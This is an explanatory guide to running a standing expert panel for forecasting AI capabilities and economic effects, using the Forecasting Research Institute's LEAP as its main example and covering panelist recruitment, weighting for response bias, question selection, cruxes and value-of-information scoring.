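# Running a standing expert panel to forecast AI capabilities and economic effects

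## What a standing forecasting panel is and what it is meant to measure

A standing forecasting panel is a fixed group of people who answer numerical questions about the future at regular intervals. The organizers keep every answer and score the panelists once they know the outcomes. Each round of questions is called a wave. Because the same people answer in successive waves, the organizers can track each person's forecasts over time as well as the group's average.

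The main example for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run since June 2025. Its panelists are AI experts, members of the US public, and superforecasters, who were chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They forecast things like how much electricity AI will use and how many working hours it will assist. FRI set up LEAP because public debate about AI has many bold claims but very few forecasts precise enough to be proven wrong.

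### The basic terms

A probability forecast attaches a percentage to an event. In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave 62%, which is the middle answer when all the experts' answers are sorted from lowest to highest.

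For questions answered with a number or a date, panelists give quantile forecasts, which are values they expect the outcome to fall below with stated probabilities. In the same wave, they forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The middle date is a best guess, and the gap between the outer two shows how unsure the forecaster is. Someone much surer of 2030 might have answered 2029, 2030 and 2031.

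A question resolves when the organizers settle its answer under the resolution criteria, which are rules they fixed in advance. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two models from the AI company Anthropic. Although many people would call that a restriction on safety grounds, the Forecasting Research Institute did not count it and left the question about restricted releases open, because the criteria required a restriction on the release itself and Anthropic had already released both models.

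A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her percentages imply. For example, if she gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so whatever happens by 2050 can't show on its own whether the 62% above was well calibrated. A skilled forecaster must also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who gave the long-run average chance of rain every day of the year would be well calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't show which days were more likely to be wet.

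Organizers grade answers against outcomes with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report exactly what they believe.

### Panels, surveys, platforms and markets

If a one-off survey is repeated a year later and the average is higher, opinion may have changed, or different people may have answered. *Methodology of the RAND Continuous 2012 Presidential Election Poll* (Kapteyn, Meijer and Weerman, 2014) describes a poll that removed this doubt by questioning the same respondents repeatedly, so changes in its results came from people changing their minds rather than from differences in who was sampled. The poll also asked voters to state their intentions as percent chances.

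Surveying different people each time can show a change in the average forecast, but asking the same people again also shows how individuals changed theirs. In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP panelists where AI would stand by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. FRI repeated the question in LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while about a quarter of participants moved by more than a full level (15% up and 11% down).

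A weakness of panels is that their members' views may shift in ways that other experts' views don't. FRI reports results back to the panelists, who can compare their forecasts with everyone else's, and a year of writing forecasts about AI may also change how they think.

On an open forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people sign up and choose which questions to answer. The site's seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, draws hundreds of entrants, and the human entrants share a $5,000 prize in proportion to their points, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An AI system won the contest for the first time in September 2026. Open sign-up works well enough for finding accurate forecasts from any source, but it is much less useful for finding out what economists think, because nobody controls who takes part.

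AI Digest's open survey, which collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025, also drew an unrepresentative group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents skewed junior and worried about AI risk. Their median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. So a self-selected crowd can forecast well without representing any group a policymaker could name.

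A prediction market such as Kalshi uses money instead of points. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the current price serves as the crowd's probability. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by betting against it, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But the market produces only a single price, with no record of what each kind of expert believes or why.

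Markets also leave out many questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* includes the complaint that markets and Metaculus cover only a small set of general-interest questions. Markets have also been slow to try conditional forecasts, which predict one outcome assuming another event occurs, partly because the operator has to refund everyone if the assumed event never happens. A panel can ask for these forecasts directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in LEAP's tenth wave, the median expert put US life expectancy in 2100 at 85 years if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Few traders seem likely to tie up money for that long, but panelists lose nothing if their answers for 2100 are careless.

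Besides LEAP, another standing panel of forecasters began in 2023 on DellaVigna and Vivalt's Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers post forecasting surveys about their studies. *Apply to join the SSPP Forecasting Panel!* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2026) invites people to apply to that panel. FRI mostly draws up lists of the experts it wants and invites them.

### Earlier surveys of AI experts

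Researchers had surveyed AI experts for about a decade before LEAP. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published an early survey in 2014, mainly to gauge the range of opinion on the future of AI. Katja Grace and colleagues followed in 2018 with a survey that asked for forecasts of specific AI milestones, and surveys in 2022 and 2024 reused those questions with slight changes. This series did much to move the subject from general opinion toward forecasts that people could later check.

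Earlier surveys of AI experts left three gaps. First, most drew their experts from the author lists of leading AI conferences, which excluded economists, policy specialists and many people in industry. Second, they mostly paid respondents for taking part, regardless of the quality of their answers, and the questions were often not detailed enough to score. Third, they rarely tracked the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), LEAP's founding paper, notes a partial exception in a footnote, which is that two studies from 2022 matched some of their respondents to the answers the same people had given Grace's team.

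The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forerunner to LEAP in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the organizers' two aims. The first was to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The second, which LEAP inherits, was to see whether accuracy on short-term questions was correlated with particular long-term forecasts.

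### Five problems for any such survey

Murphy and colleagues name five problems with surveys of this kind and designed LEAP to address them, though they don't say they have solved all five.

The sample may be too narrow because the sampling frame, the list of people who could be invited, leaves out part of the group of interest, or because the people who reply differ from those who don't. In the 2018 survey, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than nonrespondents, and people with those traits tended to expect human-level AI sooner. FRI widened the frame to four expert communities and weights the answers so that the respondents resemble the frame. Such weighting can correct for traits that the organizers can observe, such as career stage, but it can do little about skeptics who decline because they find the exercise silly.

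Views also change, and in a field that moves this fast a survey goes out of date quickly. Repeated waves are the obvious remedy.

If a question is ambiguous about what would count as a "yes", two forecasters with opposite views can both claim afterward to have been right. LEAP's panelists see the resolution criteria when they make their forecasts, but FRI still had to drop a question about the use of AI in school lessons from its first report because too many panelists had misread it.

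Long-range forecasts are harder to evaluate because a government making a decision this year can't wait until 2040 to learn which experts were more accurate. FRI mixes questions that resolve within months with questions that resolve decades out, hoping to learn what the most accurate short-term forecasters believe about the long term. This assumes that people who are good at forecasting next year's benchmark scores also have better judgment about the 2040s. That may be true, but the plan does not establish it.

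The last problem is getting panelists to answer carefully and honestly. Forecasting is tiring, and busy experts may rush through a long survey. They may also give answers they don't believe, for instance by overstating a risk in the hope of encouraging regulation. LEAP supplies background information and historical figures with each question, and FRI ties part of the panelists' pay to accuracy through proper scoring rules. Panelists do seem to make an effort. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, while the Pew Research Center aims for ten to fifteen minutes in its regular panel of the American public. The incentive for honesty is limited, because FRI can base pay on accuracy only for questions that resolve while the project is still running.

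### LEAP's purpose and size

FRI launched LEAP with money from Craig Falls and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and plans to run it for at least three years. The first report, in November 2025, covered 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

The experts come from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. Murphy and colleagues looked for the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult, a narrower group than everyone who knows about AI and one that strongly favors prominent people. The superforecasters have a proven forecasting record, though mostly in geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* lists two sources for them, the top 2% of entrants in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency and the forecasters whom the company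 Good Judgment certifies from its own open contests. The public sample shows where ordinary people's expectations differ from those of specialists.

The panel directly measures what experts believe. For example, the first report's figure of 7% for AI's share of US electricity use in 2030 is the median forecast of a particular group of experts in 2025. Only scoring can show whether that forecast is also a good guide to 2030.

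The panel also measures how unsure each expert is and how much the experts disagree with one another, which an average forecast doesn't show. In the first three waves, uncertainty within individual forecasters accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between them for 51%. Panelists also write short explanations of their forecasts, called rationales, which came to 1.7 million words over those waves and are the best evidence of why panelists disagree.

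The first three waves dealt with general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social impact. The fourth, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in November and December 2025, asked how AI would affect AI research itself. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers that wave. FRI published the fifth on February 23, 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Later subjects have included robotics, the economy, timelines for human-level AI and catastrophic risk. The tenth wave, on the possible benefits of AI, closed on July 7, 2026. FRI has published waves slightly less than once a month.

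The organizers of a standing panel first decide whose beliefs matter and recruit those people. They then collect ideas for questions, choose a few, and word each so that a stranger could resolve it years later, which is especially hard for questions about economic effects. Next they run the survey, combine the answers, and track how views change. They score the forecasts they can as outcomes become known, and for questions with no outcome expected soon, they need some substitute for the true answer. They can then compare the panel's record with those of other forecasters, now including AI systems, and decide how much weight to give its forecasts.

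## Choosing and recruiting the panelists

### Deciding who counts as an expert

Recruiting works better when the organizer first decides whose beliefs are of interest, turns that into rules an assistant could apply to any name, and then builds the sampling frame from the people who meet the rules. If she sends out invitations before defining "expert", she can report what the respondents believe, but not whom they represent.

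Different selection criteria favor different experts. Citation counts favor academics with long careers. Selecting people who work at leading AI companies brings in those who build the systems, many of whom publish little. Selecting by press attention brings in people politicians have already heard of. FRI used all of these criteria and drew up a separate list for each of its four expert communities.

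People on a recruitment list may still not meet the panel's criteria. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate one-off survey by several of the researchers behind LEAP. Ninety economists completed it, but only 69 met the team's criteria when it checked them.

### The four lists

To find computer scientists, FRI started with OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. As Murphy and colleagues describe, FRI took papers on AI topics from 2012 onward, dropped those with fewer than 30 citations, and added up each author's citations. FRI listed the 200 authors with the highest totals. Raw totals favor people who have been publishing for decades, so FRI also divided each paper's citations by its age in years. It used these adjusted totals to pick another 100 people who had first published within the past 12 years.

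To reach younger researchers, FRI added lead authors from the best-reviewed papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main machine learning conferences. It scored each paper by multiplying every reviewer's rating by that reviewer's stated confidence, and it took more authors from recent years.

The researchers on these lists are successful, but they have not necessarily thought about where AI is heading. The topics in the OpenAlex search include machine learning for mineral prospecting and earthquake warnings. A highly cited author in one of those areas may have no better idea than an economist of what AI will be able to do in 2030.

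FRI found economists through RePEc, an index of economics papers. It invited up to 300 of the most cited authors from a search for papers on technological change that mention AI in the title, abstract or keywords. It also invited the top 57 authors from a wider search on innovation and economic growth (the plan was 50, but there was a clerical error). From both groups it kept only people with at least 400 citations or a post at a top-50 economics institution. It then added 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, who are prominent economists from all fields. Including economists who don't study AI seems wise, since people who choose to study its economic effects may be more inclined to think those effects are large.

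To find industry staff, FRI used two rankings of AI developers, one based on the computing power used to train their models and the other on their models' performance on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. The top 15 institutions in each ranking gave 20 different labs. FRI looked for ten people from each of the top five in a ranking and six from each of the others, using published lists of contributors, and found 209 of the 220 people it wanted. It also used Crunchbase, a financial database, to identify the 30 private AI companies that had raised the most money, such as Waymo and Databricks. It sampled technical staff from these companies at random and found 370 of a planned 550. Crunchbase had no contact details for ten of the companies, so staff at a secretive company are less likely to be invited, even if the company is important.

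To find policy researchers, FRI merged two lists of think tanks that work on AI, which gave 62 institutions or AI programs within larger institutions. It picked five research staff at random from each, so a small institute got as many places as a large one. FRI also invited researchers from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

Finally, FRI took the 173 people whom *TIME* magazine named among the most influential in AI in 2023 and 2024 and sorted them into the four communities.

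### Enlarging the lists and asking for referrals

The original lists of 1,773 people didn't yield enough respondents, so FRI expanded them to 4,013. Most of the new computer scientists came from further down the citation rankings, and FRI also added eight professors from each of ten leading university departments. The new economists had spoken at or attended events on the economics of AI, and the new industry staff mostly came from the same companies as before.

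When recruiting from think tanks, FRI invited 20 more people from any institution where 10% or fewer had responded, and ten more where the rate was between 10% and 20%. Without these extra invitations, the policy group would have filled up with people from the institutions whose staff were most interested in forecasting. But a researcher who agrees to join when nearly all her colleagues don't may not be typical of her institution.

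FRI also asked people it had invited to recommend others. Most people recommend colleagues who think as they do, so FRI asked each person to name two people they expected to mostly agree with and two they expected to mostly disagree with, and let them add more names. This produced 172 more invitees. To stay on the panel, they had to meet the rules for one of the other lists, have over 1,000 academic citations, or have over 300 if they were still students or junior researchers. Only seven of those who enrolled met none of these criteria.

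Asking people to name their opponents is an easy precaution and probably worth copying. It works less well if those opponents are more likely than others to decline. It may also miss people outside the debate, since people tend to think of opponents they have already argued with.

### How many people said yes

Murphy and colleagues give the size of each expanded list and the number of people from it who completed at least one survey. The response rates below are the second number divided by the first. The last column counts participants by their current job instead of by the list they came from.

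| Community | People on the list | Participants from the list | Response rate | Participants by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The totals of the two participant columns differ by 59 people. Reclassification explains part of the difference within each row. For example, someone FRI found through a well-cited paper who now works at an AI lab counts as computer science in one column and industry in the other. But reclassification doesn't change the total. The 59 are most likely people who joined through referrals and so were never on the original lists, perhaps along with some Epoch AI staff. If all 59 were referrals, about a third of the 172 people referred took part. That is roughly five times the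 rate for everyone else, which is plausible for people whom a colleague had recommended.

A response rate of 7% isn't unusual for this kind of work. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for a survey that took about eight hours, and 147 (3%) completed it. They invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists as a separate group, but only two people from that group were in the final sample. Filling a panel with famous experts will likely take a great many invitations.

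A low response rate biases the results when people's willingness to answer is correlated with their views about AI. If the 7% who joined think like the 93% who didn't, the panel is just smaller than it could have been.

### Who was more likely to answer

FRI compared respondents with invitees on several traits. The two groups were fairly close in experience and prominence. Half of the respondents had more than ten years in their field, versus 56% of the invitees, and the top-cited computer scientists who responded averaged 120,000 citations, versus 148,000 for those invited.

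The invitees and respondents differed widely on two other traits. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will do the most good, made up 14% of the invitees but 28% of the respondents. FRI defined these ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk. Employees of the top AI labs were underrepresented, making up 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the respondents. These percentages imply that invitees with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as those without, and that top-lab employees were about 40% as likely to respond as people who worked elsewhere.

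Both differences matter for a panel on AI because either trait could easily be correlated with views on how fast AI will progress or how dangerous it will be.

### Correcting the balance with weights

The usual remedy is to weight respondents so that members of overrepresented groups count for less. For a single trait, the weight is the group's share of the frame divided by its share of the respondents. Someone with ties to effective altruism gets a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and everyone else gets 86/72, or about 1.19.

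Suppose the panelists with these ties give some event a 40% chance on average, and the others give it 20%. The overall average is 25.6% without the weights and 22.8% with them. Even with a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups, halving one group's weight moves the average by less than three points.

The same sum for lab staff gives 18/8, or 2.25, for each top-lab employee and 82/92, or 0.89, for everyone else.

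Matching both traits at once is harder because some people have both. Raking adjusts for one trait at a time and cycles through the traits repeatedly. Take 100 respondents, of whom 28 have ties to effective altruism and eight work at top labs, and suppose that four are in both groups (an overlap invented for this example). The table shows their total weight at each step.

| Group | Respondents | After matching altruism ties | After matching lab staff | Final total | Final weight per person |
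|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, top lab | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.19 |
| Ties, works elsewhere | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 0.38 |
| No ties, top lab | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 3.31 |
| No ties, works elsewhere | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 1.07 |

The first step brings panelists with ties to effective altruism to their target of 14, but it lowers lab employees from 8 to 6.8, because half of them have such ties. Raising lab employees to their target of 18 then pushes the effective altruism group back up to 15.9. A few more rounds bring both groups to their targets. The final weights are quite different from those calculated using one trait. For example, a lab employee without ties to effective altruism has a weight of 3.31 instead of 2.25.

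The drawback is that four people now supply 13% of the total weight, so one odd answer from any of them affects the result more. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 76, so the weighted answers are about as precise as those of 76 equally weighted people.

FRI weights its experts by raking on eight traits: years of experience, age, gender, continent, education, field, ties to effective altruism and employment at a top lab. Its brackets allow more than 6,000 combinations of these traits, and 339 experts are too few to match them all, so raking matches only the overall share for each trait.

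The targets come from the original lists, before FRI enlarged them, except that each of the four communities gets a quarter of the weight. The equal split is FRI's judgment. The communities' shares of the invitees ranged from 16% for policy to 36% for industry, and nobody knows the "true" proportions of AI expertise.

### What weighting changed and what it can't fix

In the first wave, weighting reduced the share of panelists with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12% and raised the share of top-lab staff from 8% to 16%, both near their targets. It also raised the share with a postgraduate degree from 77% to 79%, slightly further from the 75% target.

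Weighting the responses barely changed the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted medians on every question in the first three waves, and in each wave the typical change for experts was zero. The largest change was 0.38 of a standard deviation, on a question in the second wave. None of the headline conclusions changed. The statistical tests that compare one group's forecasts with another's don't use the weights, so those comparisons aren't adjusted for who answered.

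The people who respond to a survey may differ from those who were invited. Karger and colleagues found that their economists were younger and more European than the people they had invited, so they weighted the responses by experience and continent to correct for this. Weighting had a small to moderate effect on forecasts of economic growth. It shifted the long-range forecasts of how many people will be in the labor force more, but still well within the range of uncertainty. They didn't weight their AI industry and policy groups because these had only 27 and 25 people.

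LEAP's stable results don't prove that its panel is free of selection bias. Suppose half of 1,000 invitees expect rapid AI progress and half don't. If 10% of the first half respond and 5% of the second, the panel will have 50 people who expect rapid progress and 25 who don't. If the split and response rates are the same among young and old, professors and lab staff, and Europeans and Americans, two-thirds of the panelists in every group will expect rapid progress, and reweighting the groups won't change that proportion.

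Something like this may well be happening in LEAP. Response to the survey clearly depended on one trait related to people's views of AI, ties to effective altruism, and it may have depended on others that FRI could not look up.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias among the limits of expert surveys and says LEAP addresses some of these limits by asking the same people repeatedly. But repetition doesn't correct selection bias, because a panel that leans one way at the start will carry that lean from wave to wave. A follow-up with people who declined, such as a single two-minute question, might reveal more about the bias.

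### Why include superforecasters and the public?

AI experts have spent their careers in the field, which may bias their forecasts as well as inform them. Most superforecasters don't have that attachment, and their accuracy has been measured. If they read the same background material as the experts and arrive at similar numbers, the experts' forecasts are less likely to be the result of such bias. The main doubt is whether accuracy in forecasting geopolitics carries over to AI.

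They are also much easier to recruit. FRI invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment, and 60 took part. It does not weight their answers.

On the repeated Technological Richter Scale question, superforecasters began with lower expectations than the experts but have closed about half of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters raised their mean forecast by 0.39 of a level, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts raised theirs by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters don't always give lower forecasts than experts, though. The Institute found that the median superforecaster put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

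The public is worth including for a different reason, which is to learn what voters expect from AI. A politician may want to know that they expect much less than specialists do, even though few people would consult a random sample of Americans to learn how well AI will do at research mathematics. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, reports that the public predicted less progress than specialists in 71% of comparable forecasts.

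FRI recruited this group from CloudResearch Connect, an online platform where people take surveys for money. FRI invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier projects, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree, because it had too few of both. It weights the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race and ethnicity, income, education and political party.

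A stricter method is to recruit from a sample of home addresses, as the research organization NORC does for its US panel, AmeriSpeak, so that people who would never sign up for a survey website can still be invited. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Technical Overview* reports that about 7,000 households joined in 2015 from a sample of around 60,000 addresses, or roughly 12%. LEAP's public panelists all do paid tasks online, and they may well be more familiar with AI than other people of the same age and education.

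Carelessness does not seem to explain the public group's low forecasts. FRI knew from an earlier project how accurate 832 of its members were, and compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% of the forecasts and more progress on 22%, with no detectable difference on the other 50%.

### How large a panel needs to be

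The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. If they were a random sample and half of them agreed with a statement, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. For the 60 economists alone, it would be about 13 points. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many people, so an organizer who wants precise results for each field needs a far larger panel than one who only wants a figure for experts as a whole. She also needs spare members, since people drop out.

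Small groups make it easy to miss real disagreements between them. *Introducing LEAP* reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert communities (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. FRI takes this to mean that the four communities expect much the same future. That's a reasonable reading, and it suggests that the equal split between fields has little effect on the overall numbers. But with 60 people in each of two groups, the shares agreeing with a statement would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be significant, so the test could miss it if economists were noticeably more skeptical than industry staff.

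Expanding a lopsided panel to 3,000 people recruited in the same way would narrow the margins of error but would not reduce the bias.

### Conflicts of interest and inside information

Many AI experts stand to gain from what others believe about AI. Of the 76 industry panelists, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia and may own shares in their employer. Policy researchers may have spent years arguing for or against regulation. Superforecasters have interests as well. Good Judgment points out that in the fifth wave, FRI asked them when AI would beat their own benchmark.

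Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as free of the financial incentives that may distort what industry leaders say in public. This seems too strong, because the panel includes those leaders' employees and weighting roughly doubles the influence of top-lab staff. A better argument is that panelists have a much weaker incentive, since a chief executive's prediction can attract investors, while a single panelist's forecast is one of many combined into a median. Industry staff have also shown no sign so far of giving systematically higher forecasts than the other experts, though the groups compared are small. Excluding everyone with a stake would remove most of the people who have built the systems, so it seems more sensible to publish results by employer type and let readers check for a slant themselves.

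Inside information is a more awkward problem. A lab employee may already know how an unreleased model scored on a benchmark that the panel is forecasting. If she uses that knowledge, she may break a confidentiality agreement and would have an unfair advantage in a contest that pays prizes for accuracy. The problem isn't confined to labs. Epoch AI, for example, runs FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that LEAP asked about in its first wave, and has staff on the panel.

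FRI lets panelists waive a question when they have inside information, and several have done so. This protects the panelists and keeps the contest fair, but the median then leaves out the people who know the most about the question. Waivers can also change the mix of respondents from one question to the next, so organizers who allow them should record how many people waive each question and where those people work.

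## Collecting question ideas and choosing among them

FRI tells LEAP's experts that each survey will take 30 to 40 minutes, which is enough time for five or six forecasting questions. Twelve waves a year therefore allow 60 to 72 questions, on topics ranging from data centers to loneliness. Organizers can easily find more ideas than that, so most of their work is choosing among them.

### Where the ideas come from

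According to Murphy and colleagues, FRI draws question ideas from academic papers, technical and policy reports, prediction platforms, the public writings of leading AI figures, and its own earlier research. It also takes suggestions from an academic advisory board and the panelists, and anyone else can propose a question through an online form.

Papers and polls are convenient sources of questions because someone has already measured the quantity to be forecast. A July 2025 AP-NORC poll found that 6% of US adults used AI for companionship at least once a day, and LEAP's panelists forecast what that figure will be in later years. The poll gives them a starting point, and FRI can settle the answer as long as somebody repeats the poll.

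Claims by AI leaders are attractive sources of questions because people already want to know whether to believe them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon". In LEAP's fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion. FRI reported that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by the end of 2032, and printed Altman's remark beside the result. But FRI's version requires at most half the staff, ten times the valuation and three companies, so a panelist could agree with Altman and still answer 2035. If the aim is to test a public claim, it's better to keep the claim's numbers.

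Panelists know what people in their field are arguing about, so they may raise subjects that the organizers would miss. Their suggestions probably come mostly from the keenest members, though, so they don't reliably show what the panel as a whole thinks is important.

### Building a question from free-text answers

Sometimes the organizers know the subject they want to ask about but not the possible answers. FRI has handled this by spreading the question over two waves.

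In the first wave, panelists answered two open questions in their own words. One was about the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025, and the other was about the limitations that experts would identify in 2030. FRI's staff grouped the answers into seven limitations:

- hallucination or inaccuracy
- shallow reasoning
- lack of long-term memory
- limited ability to generalize
- limited metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and continual learning
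- limited embodiment or robotics
- limited collaboration between systems

In the second wave, FRI gave panelists this list with a short definition of each item. For each limitation, they forecast what percentage of LEAP's expert panelists would agree, at the end of 2030, that it was serious for the best AI systems. An answer of 70% for hallucination means that seven in ten experts will still see it as a serious problem, not that there is a 70% chance it will be one. FRI can check the forecast by asking the experts.

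In the second wave, panelists described the main barriers to AI adoption, and staff reduced the answers to eight: unreliability, restrictive regulation, cost, poor data, difficulty of integration, too few uses, lack of AI literacy, and "social-cultural anomie". In the third wave, panelists forecast the share of experts who would say in 2030 that each barrier had significantly slowed adoption relative to popular expectations in 2025.

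The Delphi method, an older way of polling experts over several rounds, also traditionally opens by having panelists name the issues themselves. This keeps the organizers from limiting the discussion to what they had already thought of, but they still have a lot of discretion when they sort the answers. FRI's fifth item, for example, combines two abilities, and an expert in 2030 may think AI systems have only one of them. A simple safeguard is to have two people sort the answers separately and then compare their lists.

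The list also becomes outdated quickly. A list written in 2025 can't include a limitation that people first notice in 2028, so panelists can't forecast agreement with it. Because the method also takes up a question slot in two waves, it makes most sense for subjects that have no standard measure.

### What makes a question worth asking

The right criteria depend on the purpose of the questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) wanted questions for testing AI forecasters, so they gave priority to ones that resolve clearly and soon, reward research and good judgment, and have probabilities that aren't close to 0% or 100%. They treated usefulness for decisions as secondary. An expert panel should put it first, because a government or company has little reason to consult economists and AI researchers about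 something that wouldn't affect its plans.

Disagreement among experts is another sign of a good question. When FRI asked what share of 2040 sales of newly approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs, a quarter of the experts gave a median forecast of 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less. At least one of these groups will be far off, which will help show whose judgment to trust. The outcome would do little to show this if all the experts had said 25%.

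Agreement can be worth reporting too, but it may hide a disagreement that a different question would reveal. In the fourth wave, the median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain at around 7% of new hires at 15 top technology companies through 2040. Some panelists blamed AI for the low figure, and others blamed the wider economy. The two explanations imply different policies, but the hiring figure alone can't distinguish between them.

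Organizers also need a practical way to find out the answer to each question. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert to resolve 100 questions by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance. The most troublesome questions were about obscure events that had not happened. News outlets would report an attack on a NATO country, but few would report that an official had failed to publish a tender for an undersea cable.

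Lastly, the answer to a near-term question should tell people something about the long term.

### Cruxes

A crux is a near-term question on which camps with different long-run views give different forecasts. Suppose one camp expects AI to do most office work by 2040 and another doesn't. The first camp gives an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a demanding test of office work next year, and the second gives 20%. If a system passes, an observer who started out neutral should put about 80% on the first camp having the better understanding of AI, because that camp considered the result four times as likely as the second did.

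Suppose the camps are instead asked whether next year's electricity use will pass some level, and they give probabilities of 60% and 55%. If it does, the observer's confidence in the first camp should rise only from 50% to 52%. The question might matter to a power company, but it would do little to settle the argument about 2040.

A camp can still be right about a single crux by luck. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's remedy of asking clusters of questions whose answers together give early signs of which imagined future is coming.

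FRI has looked for cruxes by bringing together people who already disagreed about AI risk and having them forecast the questions that divided them. Murphy and colleagues report that these projects found nearer-term cruxes, though debate didn't easily resolve disagreements about extreme outcomes. For LEAP, they plan instead to use panelists' answers to identify groups that disagree. They will sort panelists who answer many questions similarly into "schools of thought," then search for near-term questions on which the schools differ most. This suits a standing panel well because the same people have answered questions on many subjects.

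### Measuring how informative a question is

A question can also be valuable because its answer would change one person's mind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find and score such questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Every interview started from the "ultimate question" of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

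The interviewee gave her probability of extinction. She then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. She chose the best one, added detail, and gave her probability of extinction if it happened. By default she did the same for two later dates, which produced a "conditional tree" of increasingly strong warning signs.

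Staff turned these ideas into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

The team scored each question by its value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her from her present view. Let p be her current probability for the ultimate question and c the chance that the nearer event happens. Her probability for the ultimate question will become q₁ if the event happens and q₀ if it doesn't. Then:

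Value of information = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p)

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the forecaster doesn't change her forecast and grows as the change gets larger.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will do most office work by 2040, and a 25% chance that event A will happen by 2028. If A happens, she will raise the first forecast to 50%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 10%. D is 0.2231 for the first change and 0.0367 for the second, so the value of information is 0.25 × 0.2231 + 0.75 × 0.0367, or 0.0833.

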